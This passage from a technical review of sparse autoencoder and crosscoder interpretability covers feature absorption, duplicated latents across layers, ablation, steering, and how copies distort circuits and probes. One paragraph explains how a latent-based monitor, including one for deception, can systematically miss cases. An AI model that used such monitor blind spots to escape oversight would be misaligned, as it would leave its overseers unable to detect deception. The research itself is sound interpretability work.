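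A latent can also get a low score because it fires too often. The original rate counts only missed words, so a latent that fired on every token would score a perfect 0%. Dictionaries with a high L0 tend to have first-letter latents with high recall and low precision. Chanin and colleagues found the best F1 scores at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50–100 in the second half, well below the L0 values with the least absorption. An absorption score is therefore hard to interpret without the latent's precision.

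A feature split across several latents can still have a low absorption score. If two latents each cover half of the S-words, step 2 selects both as main latents, and the absorption rate can be zero. An explanation that names only one of them would miss half the cases. SAEBench separately records the number of main latents per letter, which reveals such splits.

Random variation in absorption scores is less well studied than in scores from other SAE tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of SAEBench's measures for random noise and other faults, and advised against using two of them. Chanin left out absorption because that measure diagnoses one specific failure and doesn't assess an SAE's general quality.

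Every version of the test examines one dictionary at one layer. If the dictionary at layer 3 had a perfect "starts with S" latent, its absorption rate would be zero even if the dictionaries at layers 4, 5 and 6 also contained latents for the same feature. Running the test at every layer would produce a separate rate for each dictionary, but it would not show which latents at different layers are copies of one another or whether the later layers add anything to the feature.

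## What does an explanation miss when it names one latent?

Researchers use a named latent to detect a feature in new text, to test by ablation whether the model relies on it, to steer the model's output, and to represent the feature in a circuit. Copies of the feature cause a different error in each use.

### Detection

Suppose a monitor flags any text in which a "starts with S" latent fires, and the latent misses 15% of S-words. If the misses were random, a text with five S-words would go unflagged with probability 0.15⁵, or less than one in 10,000. But absorption makes the misses systematic. The latent never fires on "short", so a text whose only S-word is "short" goes unflagged however often the word occurs. Similarly, if a more specific latent had absorbed one kind of deception, a general deception latent would miss that kind in transcripts of any length.

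Tests of a latent's label can miss this fault. In intruder detection, a judge sees several examples on which the latent fires and has to pick out one that doesn't belong. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied this test to a model of protein structure. Of 25 latents that respond to a single amino acid, 14 passed, but the test doesn't check whether a latent fails to fire on other occurrences of its amino acid. Latents with higher recall did score better, partly because the test samples weak as well as strong activations and the high-recall latents looked more precise across that range.

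A latent can also stop firing when a description becomes more specific. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, recorded which latents fired on each of 200 nouns, with and without adjectives before it, as in "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding up to five adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the noun's original latents. If latents worked like a checklist, the shovel's latents would all have stayed on and "yellow" would have added more. The share that switched off rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth.

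Some of these losses are harmless. The count includes every latent that fires on the noun, so a latent for "word directly after *a*" would rightly switch off when an adjective comes between *a* and the noun. In a TopK SAE, any newly active latent also has to displace another. So the 20–60% figure is not the rate at which a "shovel" latent fails to detect shovels.

The team then ran the same layer's SAE on the residual stream at earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M with one adjective added, up to about 60% of the latents lost at middle layers had fired at an earlier layer, usually on the noun. The share was lower for latents lost at early or late layers. An explanation based on only one layer would miss these activations.

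At the layer where previously active latents were lost, about 80% of them had a pre-threshold encoder output near zero on the noun, and few had a strongly negative one. Bolik and colleagues interpret this as a fading signal rather than active suppression. But absorption could also produce near-zero outputs, because the absorbing encoder p − c gives exactly zero on the input p + c. Their better evidence against absorption as the main cause is that Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to reduce absorption, showed similar losses.

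### Ablation

What an ablation removes depends on where it is applied. Suppose layer 3 writes a "starts with S" feature to a word's vector at strength 1.0. Layer 5 reads that direction and adds half its strength, 0.5. Layer 6 works out the spelling independently from other information and adds 0.6, so the vector then holds the feature at strength 2.1. At layer 8, attention copies the feature to the last token of the prompt, where the model answers.

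Ablating the feature after layer 3 removes both the original 1.0 and the 0.5 that layer 5 would have added. But layer 6 still writes 0.6, which may be enough for the right answer. Ablating the full 2.1 after layer 6 leaves nothing for attention to copy. Ablating it after layer 8 changes nothing at the last token, because attention has already copied the feature there. The feature can look useless when ablated too early or too late, even though the model depends on it.

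Absorption also causes a simpler failure. Latent 6510 is already at zero on "short", so the measured effect of ablating it is exactly zero.

Other components may also respond to the ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for single attention heads across ordinary training text, though the compensation was incomplete and noisy. Such compensation does not by itself show that a backup copy switched on.

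A recent experiment supports a different explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave four models factual statements to judge true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured how much later components contributed to the verdict:

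E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the true/false signal is gone, and −1 when it is reversed. The constant "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ measures its response to the signal. If γ is negative, the component counteracts the signal in the normal model and stops doing so when the signal is gone.

Of 81 later components, 52 had a reliably negative γ and 16 had a reliably positive one. The team chose these components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for others. The components' contributions followed a straight line, even at strengths the team had left out of the fit, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only after damage would have stayed flat and then jumped.

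A latent's ablation effect can be small even when no other latent carries its feature. Suppose a latent adds 4 to the correct answer's lead, and a later component responds by subtracting 1.5. Ablating the latent also removes that response, so the lead falls by only 2.5. The experiments used neurons, attention heads and other directions in the weights, so it is still unknown how often this happens with SAE latents.

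### What happens when several latents go at once?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated whole sets of latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They used four tasks that the model must solve from examples in the prompt: copying the word that followed an earlier sequence, giving the label for certain trigger words, completing a rule about invented categories, and translating a word. They built 50,000 examples per task and kept those the model answered correctly.

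For each task, they selected latents that fired on the last token in at least 90% of examples, and checked that these also fired across nearly all prompt templates. They set all the selected latents to zero at that token and left the SAE's reconstruction error in place. As a control, they removed 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the latents fire. The table gives accuracy after the targeted ablation, then the average for the random sets, with the number of latents in brackets.

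| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% / 98.3% (5) | 65.1% / 95.7% (5) | 64.3% / 95.8% (4) |
| Labelling | 76.5% / 93.4% (25) | 18.4% / 93.6% (9) | 19.9% / 94.7% (14) |
| Rule completion | 71.3% / 94.4% (78) | 47.1% / 95.7% (22) | 17.9% / 92.1% (20) |
| Translation | 89.9% / 98.7% (27) | 72.9% / 98.2% (14) | 66.0% / 97.5% (16) |

Removing the targeted sets did more damage than removing the random sets in all 12 cases. Removing nine TopK latents reduced labelling from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the random sets left it at 93.6%. This comparison is strong evidence that the selected latents jointly matter.

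The nine latents may still not be copies of one another. Hoang and colleagues chose them because they fire regularly, and each could carry a different feature that the task needs, such as the prompt's format or the position of the trigger word. The team doesn't claim that each latent is necessary. Showing that some are copies would also require ablating latents one at a time and using a finer measure than accuracy.

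Accuracy also differs between the columns, even though the model, layer and labelling task are the same. Removing 25 ReLU latents left it at 76.5%. This removal must have left more of the relevant information in the stream, either in latents outside the set or in the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. A researcher with only the ReLU dictionary could easily underestimate what the model does at this layer.

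Laptev and colleagues found more direct evidence about copies by matching latents in Gemma 2 2B. When a latent had active matches in both the earlier residual stream and a block's output, they usually had to remove all the matches to deactivate it. In many cases, the latent was as likely to keep firing as to switch off when no active match was left, so the search by direction had missed some of its sources.

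### Steering

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, then steered them towards the passages' answers. Steering with one latent at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B worked especially well. Adjacent layers had latents with similar decoder directions, and both their similarity and their steering effect tended to fall with distance from layer 28. But when the team added the layer-28 latent's own direction at earlier layers, it worked about as well as at layer 28.

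Persistence in the residual stream would explain this. Successful steering at layer 25 shows that a later component responds to the direction, but the model might not normally write the feature until layer 27. The latest layer at which steering works is more informative, because the components that respond must come after it. The team's estimate that the pattern forms and acts mainly in layers 26–29 is plausible, but they infer it from how the similarity and the steering effects change with depth, not from what each layer writes.

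Steering several copies often works better than steering one. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped latents across the layers of Gemma 2 2B by whether they fire together. To make the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria, they ablated the China group and amplified the Nigeria group. They compared this with steering only the latent in each group whose ablation changed the output most.

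| What the steering changes | Best single latent | Whole group |
|---|---|---|
| the country | 83% | 96% |
| the fact asked for (capital, currency or language) | 83% | 93% |
| both | 75% | 90% |

The single latents already succeed most of the time, so the group brings only a moderate gain. Some of that gain may come from stronger steering. If a researcher adds the vector αd at each of five layers, the additions total 5αd by the last one, even if the five latents are exact copies. A fair comparison would give the single latent the same total strength. When Laptev and colleagues amplified matched latents over many layers, the chosen topic usually became more prominent, but the text could become less coherent.

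### Circuits

Copies can make a feature look too weak or too important in a circuit. Suppose three latents in one dictionary represent "starts with S", and each adds 0.3 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 0.9. A researcher who drops every node below 0.4 to keep the diagram readable would lose the feature, and a different feature with a single latent at 0.5 would look like the main cause.

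Copies at successive layers inflate the total instead. If layer 3 writes the feature and layers 4 and 5 only pass it on, ablating the latent at any of the three layers lowers the score by 0.9. The diagram then shows three nodes with an effect of 0.9 each, which add up to 2.7, three times the true contribution.

Two copies of a feature can also both receive no credit when either one is enough. Suppose two latents contribute a = 1 and b = 1, and the response of the later layers is min(1, a + b). Removing either latent alone leaves the response at 1, while removing both reduces it to 0. A search that ablates one node at a time would therefore leave out both latents.

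Grouping the nodes by hand helps only if the researcher can tell which belong together, and labels are a poor guide. None of the latents in the groups that Deng and colleagues found for Spain had a label mentioning Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" contained latents with labels about Scotland.

### When is one latent enough?

Many useful claims about a latent don't require a search for copies. Ronge and colleagues' steering result for the layer-18 coffee latent holds for that layer and that prompt, whatever the other latents with coffee labels do. A latent that agrees with a good probe on a fixed set of inputs is an adequate detector for similar inputs. But a researcher does need to search for copies before concluding from such results that "this is where the model represents coffee".

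Even a claim about one latent's effect needs to specify which inputs it covers. Hoang and colleagues also ablated latents that help the model link cities to countries and compared the resulting changes in next-token scores across contexts. Among latents with enough data, the changes clearly shared one direction for only 5 of 7,715 in the ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in the TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in the Matryoshka SAE.

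Large groups of latents can also be a problem because they can mix different features. In Gemma-2-9B, steering some single latents corrected more answers than a standard method that steers all the latents correlated with following the passage. On one of the two test sets, steering eight latents chosen from layers 24–28 produced the passage's answer in 75.8% of cases, compared with 43.0% for the standard method. Steering all eight also worked better than steering any one of them alone. The two methods steered different layers, so group size doesn't explain the whole difference.

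The larger group also had worse side effects. On the other test set, when the passage agreed with what Gemma had learned in training, the standard method lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 76.8%, while the smaller selection lowered it only to 99.2%.

Deng and colleagues' method can group latents that have different meanings, because it links latents at adjacent layers whenever their activations correlate above 0.9 across the tokens of a single prompt. In a short prompt, latents for "China", "name of a country" and "starts with C" might all fire on one word and nowhere else, and so correlate almost perfectly. When the team amplified the group for "sink" to get its past tense, the model sometimes wrote "sought" or "slid", and they suggest that the group may represent words beginning with S. Ablating the verb groups also lowered accuracy on questions about countries from 100% to 73%,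 though ablating the country groups left accuracy on verbs at 100%.

### How can a researcher check for copies?

A check should combine several methods, because each one misses some kinds of copy.

1. State the claim precisely: which layer, which inputs, which token and which output. Collect labelled examples that cover many subtypes of the feature, including ones absent from the latent's top activations.

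2. As in the first-letter test, list the cases that a linear probe on the residual stream recognises but the latent misses.

3. Search for candidates by direction. On the missed cases, rank the other latents by activation times alignment with the probe. A plain cut-off of 0.7 on the cosine would have rejected latent 1085. Repeat the search at neighbouring layers with a new probe for each, since the direction can drift.

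4. Search by co-activation, over many texts and not a single prompt. This can find copies whose direction has changed between layers. It can't find latents that take over when the named one is silent, so the candidates from both searches should go forward.

5. Ablate the named latent and each candidate singly, then together, and compare the results with those for matched random sets.

The probe can't replace the ablations. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a probe that predicted a property well, with an AUROC of 0.925 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), although no single latent passed the validation tests for that property. A missed case may therefore have no single latent that accounts for it.

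*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the effect a probe implies for each latent with the effect of ablating it. The probe often implied little or no effect when ablation had one, almost always because the latent never fired on the final token, where the probe read. When the two effects had the same sign, the probe overstated the effect by a median factor of about 7.5 to 11.

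The joint ablation should measure the correct answer's lead over the alternatives, because accuracy can make unrelated latents look like copies. If the lead is 1.5 and two unrelated latents each contribute 1, removing either leaves the answer right and removing both makes it wrong, just as if each were a backup for the other. The lead itself falls by 1 when either latent is removed and by 2 when both are, which shows that their effects add.

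When the latents are at different layers, the researcher also has to recompute the later activations after ablating the earlier latent. Otherwise, if layer 4 only passes on a vector from layer 3, subtracting the original activation at both layers removes that vector twice and leaves the feature with a negative sign.

With these precautions, the pattern of effects helps to tell the cases apart:

| Ablating A alone | Ablating B alone | Ablating both | Likely relation |
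|---|---|---|---|
| small drop | small drop | much larger drop than the sum | either can do the other's work |
| moderate drop | moderate drop | about the sum | separate contributions, from one feature or two |
| large drop | large drop | same as either alone | one passes on what the other wrote |
| drop | rise | same as A alone | B pushes against A's signal |

Two components aren't necessarily copies just because ablating both has a larger effect than the sum of their single effects. In the earlier example, ablating the latent lowers the lead by 2.5, ablating the opposing component raises it by 1.5, and ablating both lowers it by 2.5. The single effects add up to a drop of only 1.0, well below the joint drop of 2.5, even though the second component opposes the latent rather than copying it. The rise in the lead when the second component is ablated alone shows that it isn't a copy.

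Researchers can test whether a later latent carries an earlier one's effect by ablating the earlier latent and restoring the later one to its original value. If the answer recovers, the later latent is enough to carry the effect. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) uses similar tests on emotion-linked latents in adjacent layers.

The random sets should match the candidates in number, layer, firing rate and strength, as Hoang and colleagues' random sets did for a single layer. A further control is to ablate the named latent together with random latents, which checks whether the extra damage comes from the candidates or just from removing more latents. Tests on unrelated tasks show whether the candidate set includes other features. All of these tests need examples that weren't used to choose the candidates, because a candidate chosen for filling the gaps in one sample will look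 better on that sample than on others.

If the joint ablation still has little effect, the researcher can train a new probe on the stream after the ablation. If the new probe can still detect the feature, either the search missed a copy or the SAE never reconstructed that part of the feature, so no latent carries it. The model may not use what remains, however. If the new probe can't detect the feature at any token or layer that could affect the answer, and the behaviour survives, that is good evidence that the model doesn't need the feature for this task, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

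## Do crosscoders merge the copies across layers?

Checking for copies takes a lot of work, and researchers have to do it for every feature. A crosscoder is meant to prevent copies across layers by training a single dictionary on several layers at once. A feature that appears at layers 3 to 8 should have one latent instead of six. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the design in a 2024 note, which they asked readers to treat like results shown at a lab meeting.

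### How a crosscoder works

Let a_ℓ be the residual stream vector at layer ℓ for one token. The encoder adds up what it reads from every layer:

f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc,ℓ a_ℓ + b_enc).

Each layer has its own decoder, which rebuilds that layer's vector from the shared activations f:

â_ℓ = W_dec,ℓ f + b_dec,ℓ.

Latent i therefore has one activation f_i but a separate decoder direction d_iℓ for each layer. This lets it represent a feature whose direction changes across layers, unlike a latent in the single SAE that Lawson and colleagues trained on all layers. A crosscoder treats features at two layers as the same if they are active on the same inputs, even if their directions differ.

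The loss is

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖a_ℓ − â_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (Σ_ℓ ‖d_iℓ‖).

A latent's decoder vectors can have any length, and the latent writes more strongly at layers where its vector is longer. Multiplying each activation by these lengths in the penalty serves the same purpose as fixing the decoder lengths in an SAE.

One alternative to summing the lengths is the joint length √(Σ_ℓ ‖d_iℓ‖²), which treats a latent's decoder vectors as one long vector. Lindsey and colleagues found that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents across the whole model. They still chose the sum because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs and helps reveal features specific to certain layers.

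The comparison works because a latent that writes a vector of length one at each of four layers adds 4 to the sparsity penalty per unit of activation, as much as four separate SAE latents. If the penalty used the joint length of the four vectors instead, the latent would add only √4 = 2.

The second advantage is that the penalty removes weak contributions completely. Suppose a latent fires at strength 1 and would ideally write a vector of length b at some layer. If it writes length s instead, the part of the loss that depends on s is (b − s)² + λs. This is smallest at s = b − λ/2, or at s = 0 if b is below λ/2. Under the joint length, the penalty has zero slope at s = 0 as long as the latent writes something at another layer, so the best s is always above zero.

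However, the sum doesn't favour merging copies, because the penalty is the same for one latent covering four layers as for four latents covering one layer each. The incentive to merge comes from the limited size of the dictionary, since merging four latents into one frees three for other features.

### Which layers can a latent read?

The equations above describe an acausal crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues also tried two forms that respect the order of the layers:

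| Form | What a latent reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all the layers | the same layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | the residual stream at one layer | the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

In the acausal form, a latent's output at layer 3 can depend on information from layer 10. This form works for finding features that span layers, but it can't describe how the model computes them. To study circuits, researchers use the strictly causal form, also called a cross-layer transcoder, which leaves out whatever attention computes.

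The weakly causal form needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal form to reach the same loss. For a given amount of training compute, it did slightly better than the acausal form and slightly worse than separate SAEs. It is also available for larger models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released multi-layer dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*. Google's download page for one of these models, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists weakly causal crosscoders trained on four residual stream layers.

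### Thirteen latents or three

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical model. Features 1 and 2 are present at layer L and stay in the residual stream until layer L + 4. The MLPs at layers L + 2 and L + 3 combine them into feature 3, which fires only when both are present. Feature 3 is therefore in the stream at layers L + 2, L + 3 and L + 4.

Separate SAEs need five latents for feature 1, five for feature 2 and three for feature 3, or 13 in total. If each latent has an arrow to its copy at the next layer, the diagram has 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 arrows that only show that a feature persists. Another four arrows show features 1 and 2 producing feature 3, two for each of the two MLPs. An ideal crosscoder has three latents, and two arrows are enough to connect them.

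The smaller diagram no longer shows that two MLPs jointly produced feature 3. Lindsey and colleagues warn more generally that the crosscoder's causal description probably differs from what the model does.

### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues first compared an acausal crosscoder trained on all the layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. They rescaled each layer's activations so that every layer would count about equally. They also varied the number of latents and training steps to find the best dictionary size for each compute budget.

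With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs. But this comparison favours the crosscoder, because each of its latents has encoder and decoder weights for all 18 layers. A crosscoder with F latents takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with F latents each. At large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

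The clearest evidence of merging is that the crosscoder needed far fewer active latents than separate SAEs for the same reconstruction error. The count for the SAEs is the sum of their L0s, so a feature present at all 18 layers counts 18 times, while a crosscoder can represent it with one active latent. If the crosscoder had learned separate latents for each layer, its count would not have been so much lower.

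Grouping similar SAE latents after training could in theory achieve the same result. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult because of the randomness in SAE training, and Paulo and Belrose's results on SAEs trained with different seeds support this expectation.

The team also looked at where 50 randomly chosen latents write. For most, the decoder vector was longest at one layer and shrank before and after it, sometimes suddenly but more often gradually. Many latents wrote substantially at most or all layers. Decoder directions were much more stable than chance but still drifted, even between layers where the latent wrote strongly. One latent wrote throughout the model in a rapidly changing direction, so matching by cosine similarity would have split it into many separate features.

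Restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers didn't make crosscoders more efficient. A windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller one whose latents spanned all 18 layers and that took the same compute to train. As the window grew from one layer to all 18, the loss fell at a roughly steady rate.

### How many layers does a latent depend on?

Decoder lengths show which layers a latent writes to, but a latent that writes to eight layers may read from only one. *fmxcoders* measures reading and writing separately. Its crosscoders cover eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each has 16,384 latents and uses BatchTopK to keep an average of 64 active per token.

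The first measure uses the decoder lengths:

norm coherence of latent i = Σ_ℓ N_iℓ / max_ℓ N_iℓ, with N_iℓ = ‖d_iℓ‖.

The second replaces one layer's input with zeros and records how much the latent's activation changes:

functional coherence of latent i = Σ_ℓ S_iℓ / max_ℓ S_iℓ, with S_iℓ = E[ |f_i(a) − f_i(a without layer ℓ)| / (f_i(a) + ε) ].

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Both measures run from 1, when a single layer accounts for everything, to 8, when all eight contribute equally. In Pythia-410M, the standard crosscoder's latents averaged more than 7 for norm coherence but about 2 for functional coherence. These latents write at nearly all the layers, but their activations depend mostly on a few.

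A latent with a functional coherence of 2 can read from all eight layers. For example, if its activation falls by half without layer 10 and by one fourteenth without each of the other seven layers, its score is (0.5 + 7/14) / 0.5 = 2. BatchTopK can also raise the score. If a latent's activation is barely large enough to be kept, removing any one layer can set it to zero. Every S_iℓ is then 1 and the score is 8, even if one layer supplied half of the activation.

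### Is reading from one layer a failure?

A latent can merge a feature's copies across layers and still have low functional coherence. The low functional coherence of standard crosscoders therefore doesn't show that they largely fail to find cross-layer features, as *fmxcoders* claims it does. Suppose layer 8 writes a feature and the residual stream carries it unchanged to layer 15. Reading layer 8 is then enough to know the feature's strength at all eight layers. A latent that reads only layer 8 and writes at all eight has merged the copies perfectly, with a norm coherence of 8 and a functional coherence of 1. Every latent in a weakly causal crosscoder has a functional coherence of 1 by design.

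The examples in the paper fit this explanation. In one Gemma crosscoder, latents for digits and closing brackets had a functional coherence of 1.0, while a latent for US states and cities scored 6.9 and one for verbs of advocacy scored 7.1. The stream contains the identity of a digit from the start, so any one layer can supply it. The model may compute more abstract meanings over several layers, in which case reading all of those layers would give a better estimate.

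Norm coherence has the opposite problem, because a decoder learns to write whatever tends to be present when the latent fires. Suppose the model first represents "bank" as a riverbank at layer 10. An acausal latent for riverbanks can read this feature at layer 10 and write a general "bank" vector at layer 8, where the riverbank feature doesn't exist yet. A long decoder vector at layer 8 therefore doesn't prove that the feature is there. A researcher would need a linear probe at each layer to establish that.

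### What changes when latents read more layers?

The team behind *fmxcoders* made two changes to the crosscoder. The first is to link its weights across layers. A standard crosscoder has independent weights for every combination of stream coordinate j, latent i and layer ℓ. An fmxcoder builds them from shared parts instead. In the simpler of two versions, the encoder weights are

E_jiℓ = Σ_r W_jr U_ir V_ℓr.

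Each r stands for a direction in the stream (W) with a fixed pattern of strengths across the layers (V). Latents differ only in how they mix these shared parts (U). The main results use a more flexible version, called a tensor ring:

E_jiℓ = trace(A_j B_i C_ℓ),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. There is one matrix A_j for each stream coordinate, one B_i for each latent and one C_ℓ for each layer. The same layer pattern can then have different effects in different latents. The decoder has its own set of matrices. The team chose their sizes so that the fmxcoder has as many parameters as the standard crosscoder.

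The second change is layer masking, which replaces each layer's input with zeros 5% of the time during training, independently for every token. The crosscoder must still rebuild all eight layers. About a third of tokens (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%) lose at least one layer. A latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is missing, so training favours latents that read several.

Together, the two changes roughly doubled functional coherence in Pythia-410M, while neither had much effect alone. But masking trains the crosscoder's latents to keep their activations when a layer is missing, which is almost exactly what the metric tests. The higher score shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the latents represent the model's features better.

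The probing tests are more independent. They use six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language, a news article's topic or the profession described in a biography. For each task, the team picked the single latent that best separated the classes. The table gives the average F1 score in percent, followed by the mean squared reconstruction error.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, masking |
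|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 / 0.53 | 67.6 / 0.64 | 78.3 / 0.32 | 73.5 / 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 / 0.03 | 47.4 / 0.05 | 74.3 / 0.03 | 68.1 / 0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 / 0.22 | 47.0 / 0.31 | 78.4 / 0.22 | 71.2 / 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 / 1.58 | 51.2 / 3.29 | 81.9 / 2.03 | 73.0 / 2.07 |

The standard crosscoder had the highest reconstruction error in all four models and the lowest F1 score in three. In GPT-2 small it slightly beat the SAEs on F1, mostly because of language identification, where it scored 85.0 and the SAEs scored 67.4. It did worse than the SAEs on four of the other five tasks.

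These results are consistent with the 18-layer experiment, in which the crosscoder did better for the same total number of latents. Here, a single set of latents has to represent eight layers, while each SAE represents only one, so some loss of quality is expected. But this constraint can't explain all of the standard crosscoder's poor results, because the fmxcoders share it and do much better.

Low functional coherence can't explain the better probing results either, so they come from the shared weights. Without masking, the fmxcoder had about the same functional coherence as the standard crosscoder in Pythia-410M, yet its F1 score was 27 points higher. Adding masking raised functional coherence and lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points across the four models. In further tests on Pythia-410M, stronger masking raised functional coherence to about 4 and lowered F1 by up to 14 points.

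The team also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each latent stood for a meaning or a surface pattern such as punctuation. Between the standard crosscoder and the masked fmxcoder, the number of latents with a clear meaning rose from 160 to 2,045 in GPT-2 small, from 128 to 1,324 in Pythia-410M, from 399 to 1,195 in Pythia-1.4B and from 405 to 3,319 in Gemma. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of masking and shared weights. The judge also scored latents one at a time, so many of Gemma's 3,319 could be copies of one another.

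The main results come from one training run per model and variant, with one dictionary size and one sparsity method. They cover only middle layers, such as layers 9 to 16 of Gemma's 26, so they can't show whether a crosscoder would merge a feature's copies across all layers.

### Why do the most important latents change between runs?

In many models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take huge values on certain tokens, often the first. These massive activations can put most of the stream's variance along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that this direction holds 96.4% of the variance in the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B. A TopK SAE often reconstructs the direction from dozens of latents that are only partly aligned with it and whose other components cancel out, and the combination of latents is different in each training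 run.

To see whether crosscoders do the same, Delisle and Tan trained them on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, with three random seeds per pair. They ranked latents by how much worse the reconstruction became without them, and counted how many of the top 50 had a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7 with a latent from another run. They then repeated the experiment with the dominant direction removed from the crosscoder's input and added back to its output.

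| The two inputs | Top 50 matched, standard | Top 50 matched, direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of layer 12 | 2.7% | 91.3% |
| The same, with the dominant direction doubled in one copy | 3.7% | 83.0% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 93.0% |
| Layer 12 midway through the model's training and at the end | 2.7% | 93.0% |

Removing a random direction instead didn't help. The fault was just as bad with two identical copies, so it doesn't come from combining different layers. It mainly affects the top-ranked latents. For layers 12 and 16, about 72% of all latents had a match whether or not the team removed the direction. A researcher who starts with a crosscoder's most important latents is therefore likely to pick ones that another training run wouldn't reproduce.

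Massive activations also make reconstruction scores hard to interpret. In *fmxcoders*, the standard crosscoder explains 96.9% of the variance in Pythia-1.4B. If 96.4% of the total variance lies along one direction and the crosscoder reconstructs it perfectly, 86% of the remaining variance is unexplained (3.1 / 3.6). For the SAEs, the figure would be 60%. These are rough estimates because the two papers used different text and only partly overlapping layers.

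### False specificity

Crosscoders can also compare two models instead of two layers, which has exposed a problem with the summed penalty. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Earlier work had treated a latent as specific to the chat model if its decoder vector for the base model was close to zero. With the summed penalty, 3,176 latents met this condition, but most of them represented something the base model also contains.

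This can happen in two ways. If a feature is weaker in the base model, its decoder vector there can shrink to zero, as in the calculation with s and b. Or the crosscoder can represent a shared feature with two latents, one for each model, because the summed penalty is the same for two latents as for one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

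Their test checks how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. It finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits them,

β_base = the β that minimises Σ_x ‖β f_i(x) d_i,chat − h_base(x)‖²,

where h_base(x) is the base model's activation vector on input x. It then divides the result by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near zero means that the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means that both models have it equally. Separate versions for the reconstruction and its error show which of the two faults occurred.

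BatchTopK crosscoders largely avoided both faults. They don't penalize decoder length, and two latents for one feature take up two places in the limited number of active latents. But Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that frequent features shared by both models take up most of these places, so the crosscoder misses small changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. A rare feature present at only one layer should have a similar disadvantage, since representing it improves the reconstruction of only that layer.

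The summed penalty works the same way whether the inputs come from two models or two layers, so it can also split a persistent feature into one latent per layer. Delisle and Tan tested the penalties on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. They counted a latent as exclusive to one layer if over 90% of its total decoder length was in that layer. With a weak summed penalty, 7.3% of latents were exclusive to layer 12 and 20.8% to layer 16, but about 2,700 latents were active per token, far too many for a usable dictionary. With a more typical 63 latents active per token, the shares were 0.02% and 1.07%. The joint penalty and TopK produced no exclusive latents.

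The model presumably computes some new features between layers 12 and 16, so the true number of features that belong to only one layer is probably not zero. The count depends on the penalty, so a researcher can't use it to measure that number.

### Can a crosscoder split or absorb a feature?

Merging copies across layers doesn't prevent copies within the shared dictionary. A crosscoder latent is like an SAE latent whose decoder directions for all the layers form one long vector, so the same arguments apply. Sharding one latent's inputs among several latents with the same decoder doesn't change the loss. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* models splitting this way. Only the limited size of the dictionary discourages sharding.

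Some crosscoders do contain latents that look like the result of such splits. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) trained a crosscoder with only 1,536 latents on all the layers of TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The crosscoder has two latents for "there" with a cosine similarity of 0.98, as well as pairs for "friends" (0.84), "called" (0.80) and "box" (0.77). The labels of some pairs describe different contexts, such as "day" in "every day" and in "all day".

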